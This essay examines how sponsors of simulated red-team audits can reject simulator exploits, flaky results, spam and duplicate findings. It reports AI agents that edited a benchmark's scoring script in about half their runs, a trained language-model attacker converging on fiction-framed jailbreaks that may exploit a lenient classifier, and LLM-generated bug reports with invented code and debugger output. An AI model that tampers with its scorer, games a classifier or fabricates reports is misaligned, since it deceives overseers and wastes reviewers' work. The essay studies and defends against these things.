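Nick Cheney and colleagues had a case much like the motorbike. They evolved soft robots in a simulator that automatically used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells. With the longer steps, their lowest cells sank into the ground between checks, and the simulator pushed them out again with a force that used none of the robots' energy. This made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. The researchers raised the minimum robot size, increased the damping on contact with the ground and changed how the simulator set its time step.

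The robots had no direct control over the time step, but the search could vary their body size, which affected it. A sponsor who removes the time step from the list of parameters should therefore check whether any remaining parameter, such as the number of vehicles, affects it.

Other bugs were numerical. In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve a controller that would brake aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected the search to be slow, but it produced near-perfect solutions almost at once. They applied forces so large that the number no longer fitted in the computer's memory and rolled over to zero, and the scorer counted zero force as a perfectly gentle landing. Feldt first suspected the simulator because the problem had turned out to be so easy. A sponsor could likewise be suspicious when failures suddenly become easy to find.

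Fixing one simulator bug may only lead a search to another. William Punch and physicist collaborators searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search put every atom at the same point. The physicists corrected their model to forbid this, but the next results violated a different physical law, and the physicists gave up the collaboration.

In one story about GenProg, a program that repairs other programs by evolution, the scorer compared each candidate program's output with files of correct answers. One candidate deleted the files, and the scorer then gave every candidate a perfect score. In an audit, the same flaw would let one tester's submission change what everyone else earned, so each submission needs to run in its own fresh copy of the simulator.

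### Driving simulators that disagree with themselves

Programmers call a test *flaky* if it passes on some runs and fails on others even when nothing has changed. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) measured flakiness in five combinations of simulator and driving system, using 1,000 random tests for four of them and 100 for the slowest, with each test run ten times. The share of flaky tests ranged from 1%, for staying in lane on an empty road, to 74%, for keeping a distance from other cars in a busier setting. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of tests were flaky, depending on the definition of failure.

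In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin also ran each scenario ten times. Results differed between runs for 96 of 220 scenarios in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, but for only 3 of 1,000 in MetaDrive, a simpler one. The driving systems and scenarios were different too, so this isn't a fair comparison of the simulators. The researchers also counted a scenario as flaky if the number of violations varied. A scenario in which the car crashed once in some runs and twice in others would count as flaky, although a sponsor paying for any crash would have paid every time.

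In one CARLA scenario, a car on the right changes into the tested vehicle's lane. In one run, the car accelerated ahead before changing lanes, and the crash was severe enough to end the trip. In another, the car changed lanes while still behind, and the tested vehicle recovered from a lighter collision and finished the route.

This kind of instability doesn't show who is at fault. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists rounding errors, event scheduling and communication delays among the possible causes. It also describes lift software whose own random search made results vary even though the simulator was fully repeatable. *SensoDat* (2024), which presents a dataset of simulated driving, notes that the cause may be in the test code alone.

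Osikowicz and colleagues traced where the variation starts by recording everything the driving system observed and did, then looking for the first difference between two runs. They attributed the variation to the simulator if the observations differed first, and to the driving system if it acted differently on identical observations. In CARLA, 217 of the 220 scenarios diverged within the first three observations, which suggests that the variation comes from the way the simulator sets up a scenario. In MetaDrive, only 71 of 1,500 scenarios diverged, and the driving system started the divergence in 9 of them.

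A sponsor could use this method to find where the variation came from, but it doesn't identify the cause of the crash. If a barely different camera image makes the van hit someone, the van has a serious fault even though the simulator produced the difference.

### Agents that can edit the scorer

A scorer can also work correctly until someone changes it. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which an AI agent has to improve a machine-learning model and is scored on the model's accuracy. The scoring script is in the same folder as the agent's other files. The agent can cheat by editing that script or by letting the model train on the test answers. The three tasks are predicting credit risk, classifying small images and judging the sentiment of sentences.

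The benchmark compares four levels of protection: the agent has free access to everything, the sponsor calculates the score from a clean copy of the script, the sponsor blocks access to the test answers during training, or the sponsor does both. With free access, a scripted attacker succeeded at both forms of cheating in all 120 attempts for each of two language models. Each protection alone stopped one form and left the other fully open. With both in place, the attacker never succeeded.

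Atinafu and Cohen then ran agents instructed only to improve the score. The agents tried to change the scoring script in about half of their runs and never touched the test answers. Calculating the score from a clean copy removed the benefit of changing the script, but made the median run 25% to 31% longer.

The 50% figure pools equal numbers of runs from two types of agent, so it could mean that one type always edited the script and the other never did. It also counts any proposed edit to the script as an attempt, whatever the reason for it. Both language models were small, open and several years old, so their results are weak evidence about current agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) provides better evidence about capable agents. It found that OpenAI agents in a July test seemed driven mainly by interest in how the scorer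 worked.

The agents in the benchmark were scored on their own tasks, whereas a red team is paid when another system fails, so applying the result to audits is an inference. But a red team has the same opportunity to tamper if it can edit the program that detects failures. Testers should submit parameters, and the sponsor should run them on its own clean copies of the simulator and scorer. This stops tampering but doesn't remove bugs already in the simulator or scorer.

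### Checking whether a failure is real

The easiest check is to rerun the scenario, first with the same random seed and then with new ones. Repeats with the same seed show whether the simulator is stable. New seeds show how often the failure happens, which also matters for failures found by chance after many tries. Before the audit opens, a sponsor can measure how much instability to expect. Osikowicz and colleagues recommend running at least 30 scenarios ten times each, which takes about 25 hours if a run lasts five minutes.

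Repeating a test doesn't expose a simulator bug that recurs every time, such as the motorbike passing through the barrier whenever it starts from the same place. Repetition can also lead a sponsor to discard real failures. Amini and colleagues watched recordings of 40 flaky tests, each run ten times. The simulation broke the laws of physics in only one, when the streets disappeared and the car was left off the ground. In 11, a vehicle behaved erratically, such as by suddenly spinning round. In the other 28, the runs looked like normal driving with small differences. The researchers advise discarding only the physically impossible case and investigating the rest. A normal-looking video is a good reason not to reject a failure automatically, though it doesn't prove that the failure is real.

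Rerunning the simulation with a finer time step exposes the motorbike error, but not a mistyped friction value or a scorer that uses old positions, because those errors are the same at every step length. Running ten times as many steps also takes roughly ten times as much computing. If the van's software receives a new camera image at every step, it will see and react ten times as often, which it can't do on the street, so a real failure may disappear. The company should shorten only the physics step and leave the rate of images and commands unchanged.

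*Physical invariants* are conditions that must hold throughout a run whatever the van does. Solid objects can't pass through each other, and a vehicle can't brake harder than its tyres grip. A program can check the recorded run against a list of these conditions. It would detect the bike passing through the barrier, because a line from the bike's position at 9 metres to its position at 12 crosses the barrier. The check finds only violations that someone thought to list, as the physicists with the carbon atoms discovered. It also misses errors that break no law of motion, such as unrealistic fog in the van's camera images. A similar condition for a simulated bank is that money only moves through recorded payments.

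The sponsor can also change the parameters slightly, which helps show how far a failure extends but is weak evidence of whether it is real. The fog fault should survive if the pedestrian stands ten centimetres further away, and a failure caused by a rounding error may disappear. But the motorbike failure would survive too. If the motorbike starts ten centimetres further forward, it goes from 9.1 metres to 12.1 in one step and still misses the barrier. Its starting point has to move a full metre before a step lands inside. A small change can even make a real fault disappear. A van whose software divides by zero at exactly one speed has a dangerous bug, but the failure would vanish at any other speed.

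#### A second simulator

A stronger check is to repeat the scenario in a simulator that someone else built. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) did this for three lane-keeping systems. In one example, a system drove the same 70-metre, three-bend road in three simulators. It left the lane in two and stayed inside it in the third.

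The MultiSim paper assumes that a failure is real if it occurs in all three of the simulators it used. Only 47% of the failures found by searching in a single simulator met this test. MultiSim, the paper's own method, runs every scenario in two simulators during the search and favours scenarios on which both agree, and 70% of the failures it found met the test. An earlier method that searched in each simulator separately and combined the results afterwards reached 65%.

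The researchers didn't repeat the failures on real roads, so these percentages measure only agreement between simulators. Two simulators that share a physics engine or a method of detecting collisions will share its bugs, so they may agree on a failure that wouldn't happen on a real road. The second simulator may also miss a real failure because it lacks whatever caused it. For example, MetaDrive has no pedestrians, so it could never confirm that a van hits them.

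Suppose testers report 100 failures, of which 50 are real, and the second simulator reproduces 40 of the real ones and 5 of the false ones. Of the 45 reproduced failures, 40 (89%) are real. Of the 55 that don't recur, 10 (18%) are real, so a company that rejected them all would lose a fifth of its real findings. The company should therefore check these failures further before rejecting them. If the two simulators share enough code for 20 of the false failures to recur instead of 5, only 40 of the 60 reproduced failures (67%) are real.

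The system under test also has to run in the second simulator. Osikowicz and colleagues couldn't run their CARLA driving system in MetaDrive without substantial changes, because the sensors and data formats differ. If the two simulators then give different results, the changes may be the reason. For simulated customers, the sponsor can fairly easily switch to a language model from a different developer, but models trained on much of the same text may make the same mistakes.

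#### Replay on the real system

A replay on a closed track, like the one that confirmed the fog fault, uses no simulator, so it can expose a bug that two simulators share. But it is slow and expensive, and some scenarios are too dangerous to stage.

A replay that doesn't reproduce the failure isn't conclusive either, because the track never matches the simulation exactly. The fog may be slightly thinner, or a foam dummy may reflect more of the sensor's signal than a person's coat would. *SensoDat* notes that drones have also behaved differently in simulation and in real-world tests. The company can learn more from a failed replay by measuring the track conditions, entering them into the simulator and running it again. If the simulated van still crashes where the real one stopped, the simulator is probably wrong. If it now stops too, the original failure may be real but occur only in thicker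 fog.

Replay is much easier for an AI agent that works with software. The sponsor can connect the agent to the real bank interface, using a test account and play money, and see whether the balance still changes by itself. The customers will usually still be simulated, so this check only rules out errors in the simulated tools.

### Paying for simulator defects

Under the ordinary rules, a tester who discovers the motorbike bug can earn money from it only by disguising it as a failure of the van. The company could offer a separate, smaller payment for a report that describes the bug openly.

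Suppose a valid finding pays R, reporting a simulator bug pays b, and an exploit of that bug disguised as a valid finding has probability q of passing the checks. One such submission earns qR on average, so a tester who cares only about money will report the bug if b is greater than qR. If R is $1,000 and q is 10%, any b above $100 is enough.

That assumes a single attempt. If the tester can submit five versions and each has an independent 10% chance of passing, at least one gets through 41% of the time. Even if the company would pay for only one of them, b would have to exceed $410. If better checks reduce q to 1%, the chance over five attempts falls to about 5%, and $50 is enough. In practice, versions of one bug tend to pass or fail together, so repeated attempts are less profitable than this. Still, a small payment works only alongside good checks, because it has to exceed what the tester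 could expect to earn by hiding the bug.

The payment can also draw effort away from the van. Suppose an honest tester finds one fault in the van every ten working days and earns an average of $100 a day. If a simulator defect takes half a day to find and pays $100, looking for defects earns twice as much. The company would soon know much more about its simulator than about its van. As with impossible scenarios, the temptation grows as the van improves.

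To limit this, the company can set a fixed budget for simulator defects, pay once per root cause and accept only defects that could change a verdict. A tree with the wrong texture wouldn't qualify unless the texture caused the van's camera to misidentify the tree. The company can also pay less for simulator defects if reports about them start to crowd out reports about the van.

Simulator defects that hide real failures deserve more than the small payment, and the company could reasonably pay as much for them as for the failures themselves. If the simulated road has too much grip, for example, the van will stop in time in tests where a real van would hit someone. A tester who is paid per failure has no reason to look for this bug, since it makes failures harder to find. Yet it is worse for the company than the motorbike, which wastes money but doesn't make the van look safe.

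An AI red team needs different treatment. Training it with even a small reward for simulator defects could teach it to look mainly for those, if they are easier to find than real faults. It makes more sense to give no reward for a detected exploit, send the recorded run to the engineers and fix the bug before training continues.

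## Random and near-duplicate submissions

A tester who can't find a new fault can still try *parameter spam*, which means submitting many random or slightly altered scenarios in the hope that the sponsor pays for some of them. A few harmless scenarios will look like failures by chance, and the tester gets paid for those. A tester who has already found one real failure can also resubmit it with slightly different settings and get paid many times for the same root cause.

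### Random search and random submission

Random search is a good way to find faults. *Fuzzing* means running a program on huge numbers of random or randomly altered inputs and watching for crashes. Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024) note in *SoK* that Google continuously fuzzes more than 1,200 open-source projects, and that the developers of web browsers and the Linux kernel use fuzzing routinely. They criticize how researchers measure fuzzing, but they don't doubt that it finds real faults.

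Suppose two testers each run 10,000 random scenarios overnight and get the same 60 collisions. The first spends two days discarding collisions that don't recur and tracing the rest to three faults, then submits three reports. The second submits all 60 collisions in the morning. The company can learn of the same three faults from either tester, but if an engineer needs half an hour per collision, reviewing the second tester's submissions takes 30 hours. If the company pays $1,000 per submitted scenario, the second tester earns $60,000 and the first earns $3,000.

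The two testers searched in the same way but differed in what they submitted and who had to sort it. A sponsor therefore has no reason to forbid random search, but it needs rules that make sorting worth the tester's time. Deposits, submission limits, and the way the sponsor checks and counts findings can all help.

### Lucky false positives

Suppose the company's simulator wrongly scores a harmless scenario as a failure 1% of the time. A tester writes a script that generates 500 random variants of a harmless scenario. On average, 500 × 0.01 = 5 of them look like failures, and the chance of at least one is

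1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

At $1,000 per failure, the tester earns $5,000 on average, or $10 per variant. The script makes a profit as long as a variant costs less than $10 to produce, and most cost a fraction of a cent. The 1% figure is invented but plausible, because 1% to 5% of the tests in *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* were flaky. Some flaky tests reveal real but intermittent faults, so the share of false failures is presumably lower than the share of flaky tests.

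Rerunning each apparent failure with a fresh random seed removes most of this profit. If the errors are independent from run to run, only one false failure in a hundred will fail again. The expected number of false findings falls from 5 to 0.05, and the tester's average earnings fall from $10 per variant to 10 cents. The company reruns only the scenarios that failed the first time, so the check takes about five extra runs.

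The company has to choose the new seeds after the tester has submitted. Otherwise the tester could try 500 seeds on one harmless scenario and keep the five or so that produce a failure. In a simulator that is deterministic for a given seed, those five would fail on every replay, so the tester could supply a working reproducer for a meaningless failure.

A strict rule can also reject real failures. A van that hits the pedestrian in half of all runs has a serious fault, but it will hit the pedestrian in both of two reruns only a quarter of the time. Requiring at least two failures in five reruns would accept this failure 81% of the time, while accepting only about one false failure in a thousand.

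*FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (Sheng, Kezic and colleagues, 2026) scores AI models on how many different crashes they can cause in open-source software. Each input is run three times and counts only if all three runs crash in the same way. A model got no credit for one input that reliably made a program run out of memory for its function calls, because the crashes happened at different points in the same loop.

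A tester who finds a real but intermittent failure can often make it easier to reproduce. *Delta debugging* removes parts of a failing test, checking each time that the failure remains, until nothing more can be removed. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* adapts the method to systems whose results vary by running the shortened tests repeatedly and comparing the failures statistically. In experiments with lift software and a small mobile robot, the shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals did. The repeated runs take a lot of time, but it's reasonable to leave them to the tester who wants to be paid.

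#### Defects that repeat

All of this assumes that the simulator's errors are independent from one run to the next. Some errors recur on every run, as when the motorbike passes through the barrier. If the simulator scored 1% of harmless scenarios wrongly in this way, a batch of 500 random scenarios would still contain about five false failures, but all five would fail again on every rerun and so look to the company like the most dependable findings in the batch.

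Only the other checks for simulator exploits, such as a second simulator, can expose random scenarios that trigger a simulator defect by chance. A tester who gets paid for one of these scenarios may also work out which setting triggers the defect, and can then trigger it deliberately.

### Forty payments for one braking fault

The second kind of profit starts from a real failure. Suppose the van's brake controller is always set for a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.8. At 10 metres per second, it calculates a stopping distance of 6.4 metres, adds a metre for safety and starts braking 7.4 metres from a pedestrian. If the road's friction coefficient is below about 0.69, the van can't stop before reaching the pedestrian.

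A tester discovers this at a friction of 0.29 and submits the same scenario again at 0.30, 0.31 and so on up to 0.68. All forty scenarios end in a collision. Each is feasible, because a careful driver would have braked earlier and stopped. Each is also within the company's limits and reproducible, and would also happen with the real van. The tester earns $40,000 if the company pays per scenario, but $1,000 if it pays per root cause.

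The count of forty depends only on the step size. With steps of 0.001, the same fault would produce nearly 400 collisions, and a per-scenario payout would cover all of them.

The extra scenarios can still help an engineer. They show that the van fails on damp roads as well as icy ones, and they make it easier to check a repair across a range of settings. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) describes a tool that takes one driving failure and generates many variants that keep its root cause. It distinguishes variants that don't fail, those that fail in some other way, and those whose violation and recorded run match the original fault. A sponsor could run a tool like this on every accepted finding, but a tester paid per scenario could also use it to produce hundreds of scenarios from one finding.

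It therefore makes sense for the company to ask for one report giving the full range, such as "friction from 0.29 to 0.68", and perhaps to pay a little extra for it. But first it needs a way to tell when forty collisions have the same cause.

### Counting distinct findings

The simplest method is to measure the distance between two scenarios' parameters and treat the scenarios as duplicates if it is below a threshold. *Dynasto* (2026), a method for testing automated driving, does this with a threshold set using about 100 scenarios that people had sorted as similar or distinct.

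A program can measure the distance between two findings' parameters instantly, but that distance has no fixed relation to whether the findings share a cause. If the company requires findings to differ by at least 0.05 in friction, the brake fault still earns eight payments. The tester can earn more payments by changing settings that have nothing to do with the fault, such as the colour of the pedestrian's coat. Five irrelevant settings with two values each turn every scenario into 32. The rule can also reject a real discovery, because two different faults may appear at almost the same settings.

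A second method groups failures by what happened. *Dynasto* also records what the vehicles did during each failure, describes each moment in broad terms, and then clusters the failures. Without the broad descriptions, two cars cutting in at slightly different distances from the edge of the lane could count as different failures. In the brake example, every recording shows a van that detects the pedestrian and brakes too late, so a sensible grouping would put all forty together.

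The number of clusters still depends on what the description includes. The van hits the pedestrian at 7.6 metres per second when the friction is 0.29 and at 1.2 metres per second when it is 0.68. If the grouping separated serious collisions from light ones, the brake fault would earn two payouts. If a dirty camera also made the van brake late, the recordings would look much the same, so the tester who found the camera fault might get nothing.

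The third method is to make a single repair and check whether it removes all the failures. The company corrects the brake controller, reruns the forty scenarios and finds that the van stops in time in every one. This method comes closest to what "one root cause" means, and researchers have used it to check how well the methods that take less work perform.

### Nine faults and 57,142 crashes

Software researchers have studied duplicates longest because fuzzing produces far more of them than any human tester could. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, Klees and colleagues (2018) fuzzed an old version of cxxfilt, a small program that makes compiler-generated names readable, and collected 57,142 inputs that crashed it. Programmers had since fixed most of its faults, so the researchers built 812 later versions and ran every input on each one. When an input stopped causing a crash, they attributed the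 crash to the fault fixed in that version. They also read each fix to check that it repaired only one fault, and had to split one large update into five.

Nine repairs accounted for all but about a hundred of the crashing inputs. The two usual shortcuts gave very different counts. A *coverage profile* records which paths through the program an input used. A *stack hash* summarises the functions that were active at the moment of the crash, in this case the last three. At the van company's price, the bills would have been:

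| Rule for a distinct finding | Number of findings | Cost at $1,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| New coverage profile | 57,044 | $57,044,000 |
| New stack hash | 595 | $595,000 |
| New repair | 9 | $9,000 |

Stack hashes also merged separate faults. About 16% of the hashes matched more than one fault. The rarest fault appeared in only two inputs, and both inputs' hashes also matched other faults. A sponsor paying once per hash could have rejected that fault as a duplicate.

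Crash counts also didn't reliably show which method worked better. The fuzzer AFLFast produced significantly more "unique" crashes than its predecessor AFL, the other fuzzer in the experiment, but the difference in the number of faults was small and not statistically significant. A sponsor paying per crash would have paid far more for AFLFast's results than for AFL's, while learning about the same amount from each.

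Klees and colleagues did this for a single program and left open whether other programs behave the same way. The size of the inflation also depends on how long the fuzzers run, so there is no reason to expect a factor of 66 or 6,339 in an audit of a van or a chatbot. But *FirmReBugger* (2026) describes both overcounting and undercounting in firmware, the software built into devices. One fault can produce two different stacks if an interruption comes at a different moment, and two separate memory errors can look like one fault if they corrupt the same variable.

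#### What newer work counts

Eight years later, researchers still count signatures. *Robustness-Aware Evaluation and Enhancement of Mutation-Based Fuzzing for Bug Discovery* (2026) warns that "a bug is not a failing input" but counts distinct combinations of error type and stack trace, the standard measure in the field. It supplements this count with tests on programs containing known faults. In their benchmark, Sheng and colleagues use the error type and up to three function names. They explain that finding the root cause of every crash a model produces by hand would be impractical, and acknowledge that one fault reached by different routes can count several times.

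The benchmark limits the damage by giving no credit for repeated signatures and counting at most three signatures for each of the 77 test programs. Claude Opus 4.8 produced eleven signatures on one program and got credit for three. A similar cap would cut the forty payments for the brake fault to three, but it would also deny an honest tester payment for a fourth real fault. The model also gets immediate feedback on whether each crash is new or a duplicate. This helps an honest search, but a spammer could use it to keep altering a scenario until it counts as new.

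Language models may improve how crashes are grouped. *GPTrace* (Herter and Açilan, 2025) uses one to turn the information about each crash into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together, and then clusters the embeddings. On more than 300,000 crashing inputs with 50 known labels, this worked noticeably better than comparing stack traces by hand-written rules.

A sponsor can check its own rule for identifying duplicates with the *duplication rate* from *Pipe-Cleaner* (2024). This is the number of findings a tool reports as distinct, divided by the number of real faults behind them. For stack hashes in cxxfilt, it was about 66. To calculate the rate, the sponsor would have to investigate a whole batch of findings by hand, because a small random sample would miss most of the copies and make the rule look better than it is.

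#### Repairs that remove too much

Repairs can also be used to identify duplicate findings as they arrive. *PatchIsland* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that repairs faults found by fuzzing. The system tests each new crash against its existing repairs and treats the crash as a duplicate if one of them stops it. When it writes a new repair, it checks the waiting crashes again.

The weakness is that a repair can be too broad. Deleting a function that crashes stops every crash in it, whatever the causes. Kim and colleagues warn of a "superman patch", one complicated repair that fixes several separate faults. The van company could write one by limiting the van to walking pace. This would prevent nearly every collision, so on a literal reading of the rule, those collisions would all have the same root cause.

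If reports fixed by the same repair count as duplicates, the sponsor saves money when a repair covers many of them. The sponsor usually writes the repair, so a fair rule would require the smallest one that works and let testers see it. Counting by repair also delays payment until somebody has fixed the fault. With language models, there may be no small repair. Developers often deal with failures by training the model further, which can remove several unrelated weaknesses at once, or remove one wording of an attack and leave its cause in place. In audits of these models, the repair rule is therefore only a rough guide, and the sponsor will have to combine it with grouping reports by behaviour.

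It can also ask testers to do the grouping. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, programs found and repaired faults without human help. *ATLANTIS* (2025) reports that a program lost points for submitting several repairs for one root cause. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of the competition, a program could gain up to 7 points for correctly linking all its findings about one fault, and lose as many for linking them wrongly. The organisers reasoned that a correct link saves the most sorting work and a wrong one wastes the most. The van company could pay a small bonus to a tester who submits the forty collisions as one fault.

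### Paying for marginal coverage

Paying once per cause treats every finding as either new or worthless. Many are partly new. A sponsor can allow for that by paying each finding for what it adds to the findings it has already accepted:

payment for f = V × [C(A ∪ {f}) − C(A)].

Here A is the set of accepted findings, f is the new finding, C measures how much of the space of possible failures a set covers, and V is the price of one unit of coverage. If C counts root causes, this is the per-cause rule, so the first of the forty brake scenarios earns $1,000 and the other 39 earn nothing.

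The payments for a series of findings add up to V times the total coverage, because each finding earns money only for the coverage it adds. A tester can't earn more by splitting a finding into forty pieces, and the sponsor's bill depends on what it has learned rather than how many submissions it received. This makes the rule attractive, but only if C measures what the sponsor wants to know.

The first problem is *order effects*. Suppose C counts the kinds of weather in which the van is known to miss pedestrians, at $1,000 each. One tester shows that it misses them in fog and rain, and another shows the same for rain and snow. Whoever submits first earns $2,000 and the other earns $1,000, although they did equal work. So testers will rush to submit before they have checked their findings properly.

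Some contests soften this. *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a competition in attacking an AI e-mail assistant, reduced what it gave for a level by 5% with each successive team that solved it, down to a minimum of 75% of the full amount. This makes sense in a contest that measures skill, since each team solved the level itself. But a sponsor buying knowledge would pay at least three quarters of the full price for something it already knew.

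The sponsor could also wait until the end of the month and pay each submission its average contribution over all possible orders. Both weather testers would then get $1,500. But averaging makes duplicates profitable again, this time at the expense of other testers. If one tester submits a fault once and another submits it nine times, one of the nine copies comes first in nine out of ten orders, so the second tester gets $900 of the $1,000. Averaging over orders of testers instead of submissions fixes this, provided that testers can't open multiple accounts.

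Testers may also *withhold findings*. Suppose the company starts a new coverage record with each software release, and a tester finds failures in fog and rain after someone else has been paid for rain. The tester can earn $1,000 for fog now, or $2,000 for both after the next release if the company hasn't repaired the rain fault by then. If the tester waits, the van may drive in fog with an unreported fault for another month. To prevent this, the company can keep each fault on the record until it is repaired. It is harder to get testers to report details that earn them nothing. For example, a tester who notices that a known fault also occurs on nearly dry roads has no financial reason to mention it.

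*Artificial novelty* is harder to prevent. If C counts kinds of weather, a tester with one brake fault can submit it in drizzle, hail and sleet. Coverage goes up even though the weather has nothing to do with the fault. The scores that researchers use to compare testing methods can be raised in the same way. *SimFusion* (2026), for example, rates sets of driving failures by coverage and by entropy, which is higher when failures are spread more evenly over the categories. Such scores are useful for comparing methods that weren't designed to raise them, but once they determine pay, testers will look for the easiest way to fill an empty category.

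### Attackers that learn to repeat themselves

Near-duplicates also appear when no one is trying to cheat. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) tried to reproduce a loss of variety reported in *Learning to Attack and Defend* by training one language model to attack another and measuring how varied the attacks remained.

In each attacker update, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests. The defender answered them, and a classifier labeled each attack a success or a failure. The attacker received 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, with no reward for originality. After every two attacker updates, the defender trained on some of the successful attacks. Tava ran this three times, with 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates in each run.

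Tava measured variety as the average distance between the embeddings of attacks written for the same request, divided by the same average for the untrained attacker. A value of 1 means the attacks are as varied as they were before training. In the final checks, the three runs scored 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. The share of requests for which the first attack succeeded had risen from almost nothing to 85%, 58% and 77%.

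The attacker's successful attacks became less varied during training. The share that presented the harmful request as fiction or a thought experiment rose from 14% early in training to 63% by the end, and the share of near-identical pairs rose from 0–4.5% to 13–21%. The runs produced 541 successes over the first three updates and 5,616 over the last three. A sponsor paying per success would have paid about ten times as much for the later, narrower set of attacks.

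The exact size of the loss is uncertain, partly because the attacks also grew longer, and longer texts tend to have embeddings that are closer together. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, retention was 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. Tava decided when to stop after seeing interim results, and all three runs used the same 26 test requests. Variety rose at first in two of the runs, so a short trial could have missed the problem.

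#### Where the narrowing comes from

One might suspect the defender. As it learns to resist some attacks, fewer remain that work, and the attacker has to crowd into what is left. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tested this by leaving the defender untrained in one run and halving the attacker's learning rate in another:

| Run | Diversity retained after 12 updates | After 24 updates |
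|---|---|---|
| Defender trains too | 0.891 | 0.552 |
| Defender never changes | 0.496 | 0.519 |
| Defender trains, attacker learns at half the rate | 0.995 | 0.705 |

The attacks lost variety fastest against the defender that never changed. Training the defender delayed this loss of variety by about six updates, and slower learning delayed it further, but neither prevented it.

Tava's explanation is that some kinds of attack succeed a little more often than others and that, because the reward counts only success, training makes those kinds more common in the next round, where they succeed again. An attack whose closest match in the previous round had succeeded was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed, whether or not the defender had just trained. In all 72 updates of the original three runs, the successful attacks were more similar to one another than the attacks as a whole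 were. By the end of the run in which both models trained, more than 80% of the attacks began with the same four words.

This fits the data well, but Tava doesn't claim to have proved it. Each condition had only one run, and two runs with identical settings already differed noticeably after two updates. Tava also used the same success-only reward in every run, so the study can't show whether a different reward would stop the narrowing. The favoured attacks' small advantage could also come from the classifier, which may be too ready to count a story as a success. In that case, the attacker has found a weakness in the scorer rather than in the defender. No human checked for this.

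A human tester who earns $1,000 for a collision on a wet road will presumably try another wet road next. A long run of near-duplicates is therefore weak evidence of bad faith, and the program should change its payment rule before it considers a penalty.

An AI red team could be rewarded for attacks that differ from earlier ones, as in several existing training methods. This is a form of marginal coverage that measures the distance between texts, and it has the same weakness. Tava counted two attacks as near-duplicates if their embeddings had a similarity above 0.95, and notes that paraphrases of one template can fall below that cutoff. An attacker rewarded for distance could therefore keep using the same trick and change only the wording. It could also write shorter attacks, since even before training the shortest attacks were about a fifth further apart than the longest ones.

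## Reports without a reproducible failure

A *narrative-only report* describes a failure without the material someone else would need to reproduce it. It takes even less effort than parameter spam, which at least gives the sponsor something to run. The report may be true, but the sponsor can't tell by reading it, because an honest tester who forgot to save the random seed sends much the same report as someone who never ran the van.

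### A scale of evidence

Suppose a tester claims that the van hits a pedestrian when visibility is 40 metres. There are five levels of evidence for this claim:

| Evidence | What the company gets | What could still be false |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion | "Your van doesn't brake for pedestrians in fog" | everything, since anyone can write this about any van |
| Transcript | a log of the van's speed and its distance from the pedestrian at each moment | the log, which the tester may have edited or invented |
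| Parameters and seed | timing 3.0 seconds, friction 0.4, visibility 40 metres, the random seed and the software version | the claim that these settings cause a collision, until somebody runs them |
| Runnable reproducer | a package that sets up the scenario, runs it and shows the collision | the cause, since the package may alter the van's software or print "collision" whatever happens |
| Independent reproduction | a collision that its own engineers produced on a clean copy | the claim that the collision was avoidable, new and possible on a real street |

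A transcript from the company's records is better evidence than one from the tester, because anyone can type out a fake conversation with a chatbot in a minute. The company that hosts the chatbot may have records that let it look up the conversation if the tester supplies the account name and the time.

If a report gives parameters and a seed, the tester can't fake the result, because the company runs the scenario itself. But engineers have to set up the scenario by hand, and if the van stops in time, they don't know whether the report was false or they made a mistake. A runnable reproducer saves them this trouble, but it is a program from a stranger, so they should run it on an isolated machine.

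The company should normally pay only after independent reproduction. The lower levels can still help it decide which reports to look at first.

### The curl bounty

The curl project dropped its rewards after a flood of invented reports. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl almost thirty years ago and is still a lead developer, describes in *The pressure* how the obvious nonsense became more polished, then gave way to an even larger number of good reports from about March 2026.

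The bounty opened in April 2019. Brockmeier's *Open source security in spite of AI* (2026), an account of a talk by Stenberg, reports rewards of $500 for a minor flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one. Stenberg counted 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards by the time the bounty closed.

Most reports had always been wrong. Of the 415 the project had received by the start of 2024, 64 described real vulnerabilities, 77 mostly described ordinary bugs, and the other two thirds described neither. But the maintainers could quickly reject a typical opportunist's report, because it was output pasted from a simple scanner.

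Language models made false reports harder to recognise. In December 2023, a user reported a memory error in experimental curl code. The report was detailed, in good English, and included a proposed fix. Stenberg read the code three times in nineteen minutes without finding the error, then asked where it was. The user replied several times with invented answers, and Stenberg closed the report that afternoon.

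A report in May 2025 described an attack on curl's handling of HTTP/3, a recent web protocol, and included output from a debugger, a tool that shows what a program is doing as it runs. According to Brockmeier, the function the report named didn't exist in curl and the debugger session was fake. Stenberg thought he had wasted far too much time on the report.

In 2025 the share of reports that the maintainers confirmed fell from above 15% to below 5%, so they were reading more than twenty reports for each real vulnerability. They asked reporters to declare their use of AI, but people stopped admitting to it after three or four reports. Banned users could come back the next day with a new account. The project stopped paying for reports on 31 January 2026.

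Stenberg suspects that the bounty money explains a large part of this, but he also suggests that earlier researchers may have already found the easy flaws. Other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, had no comparable rise in reports.

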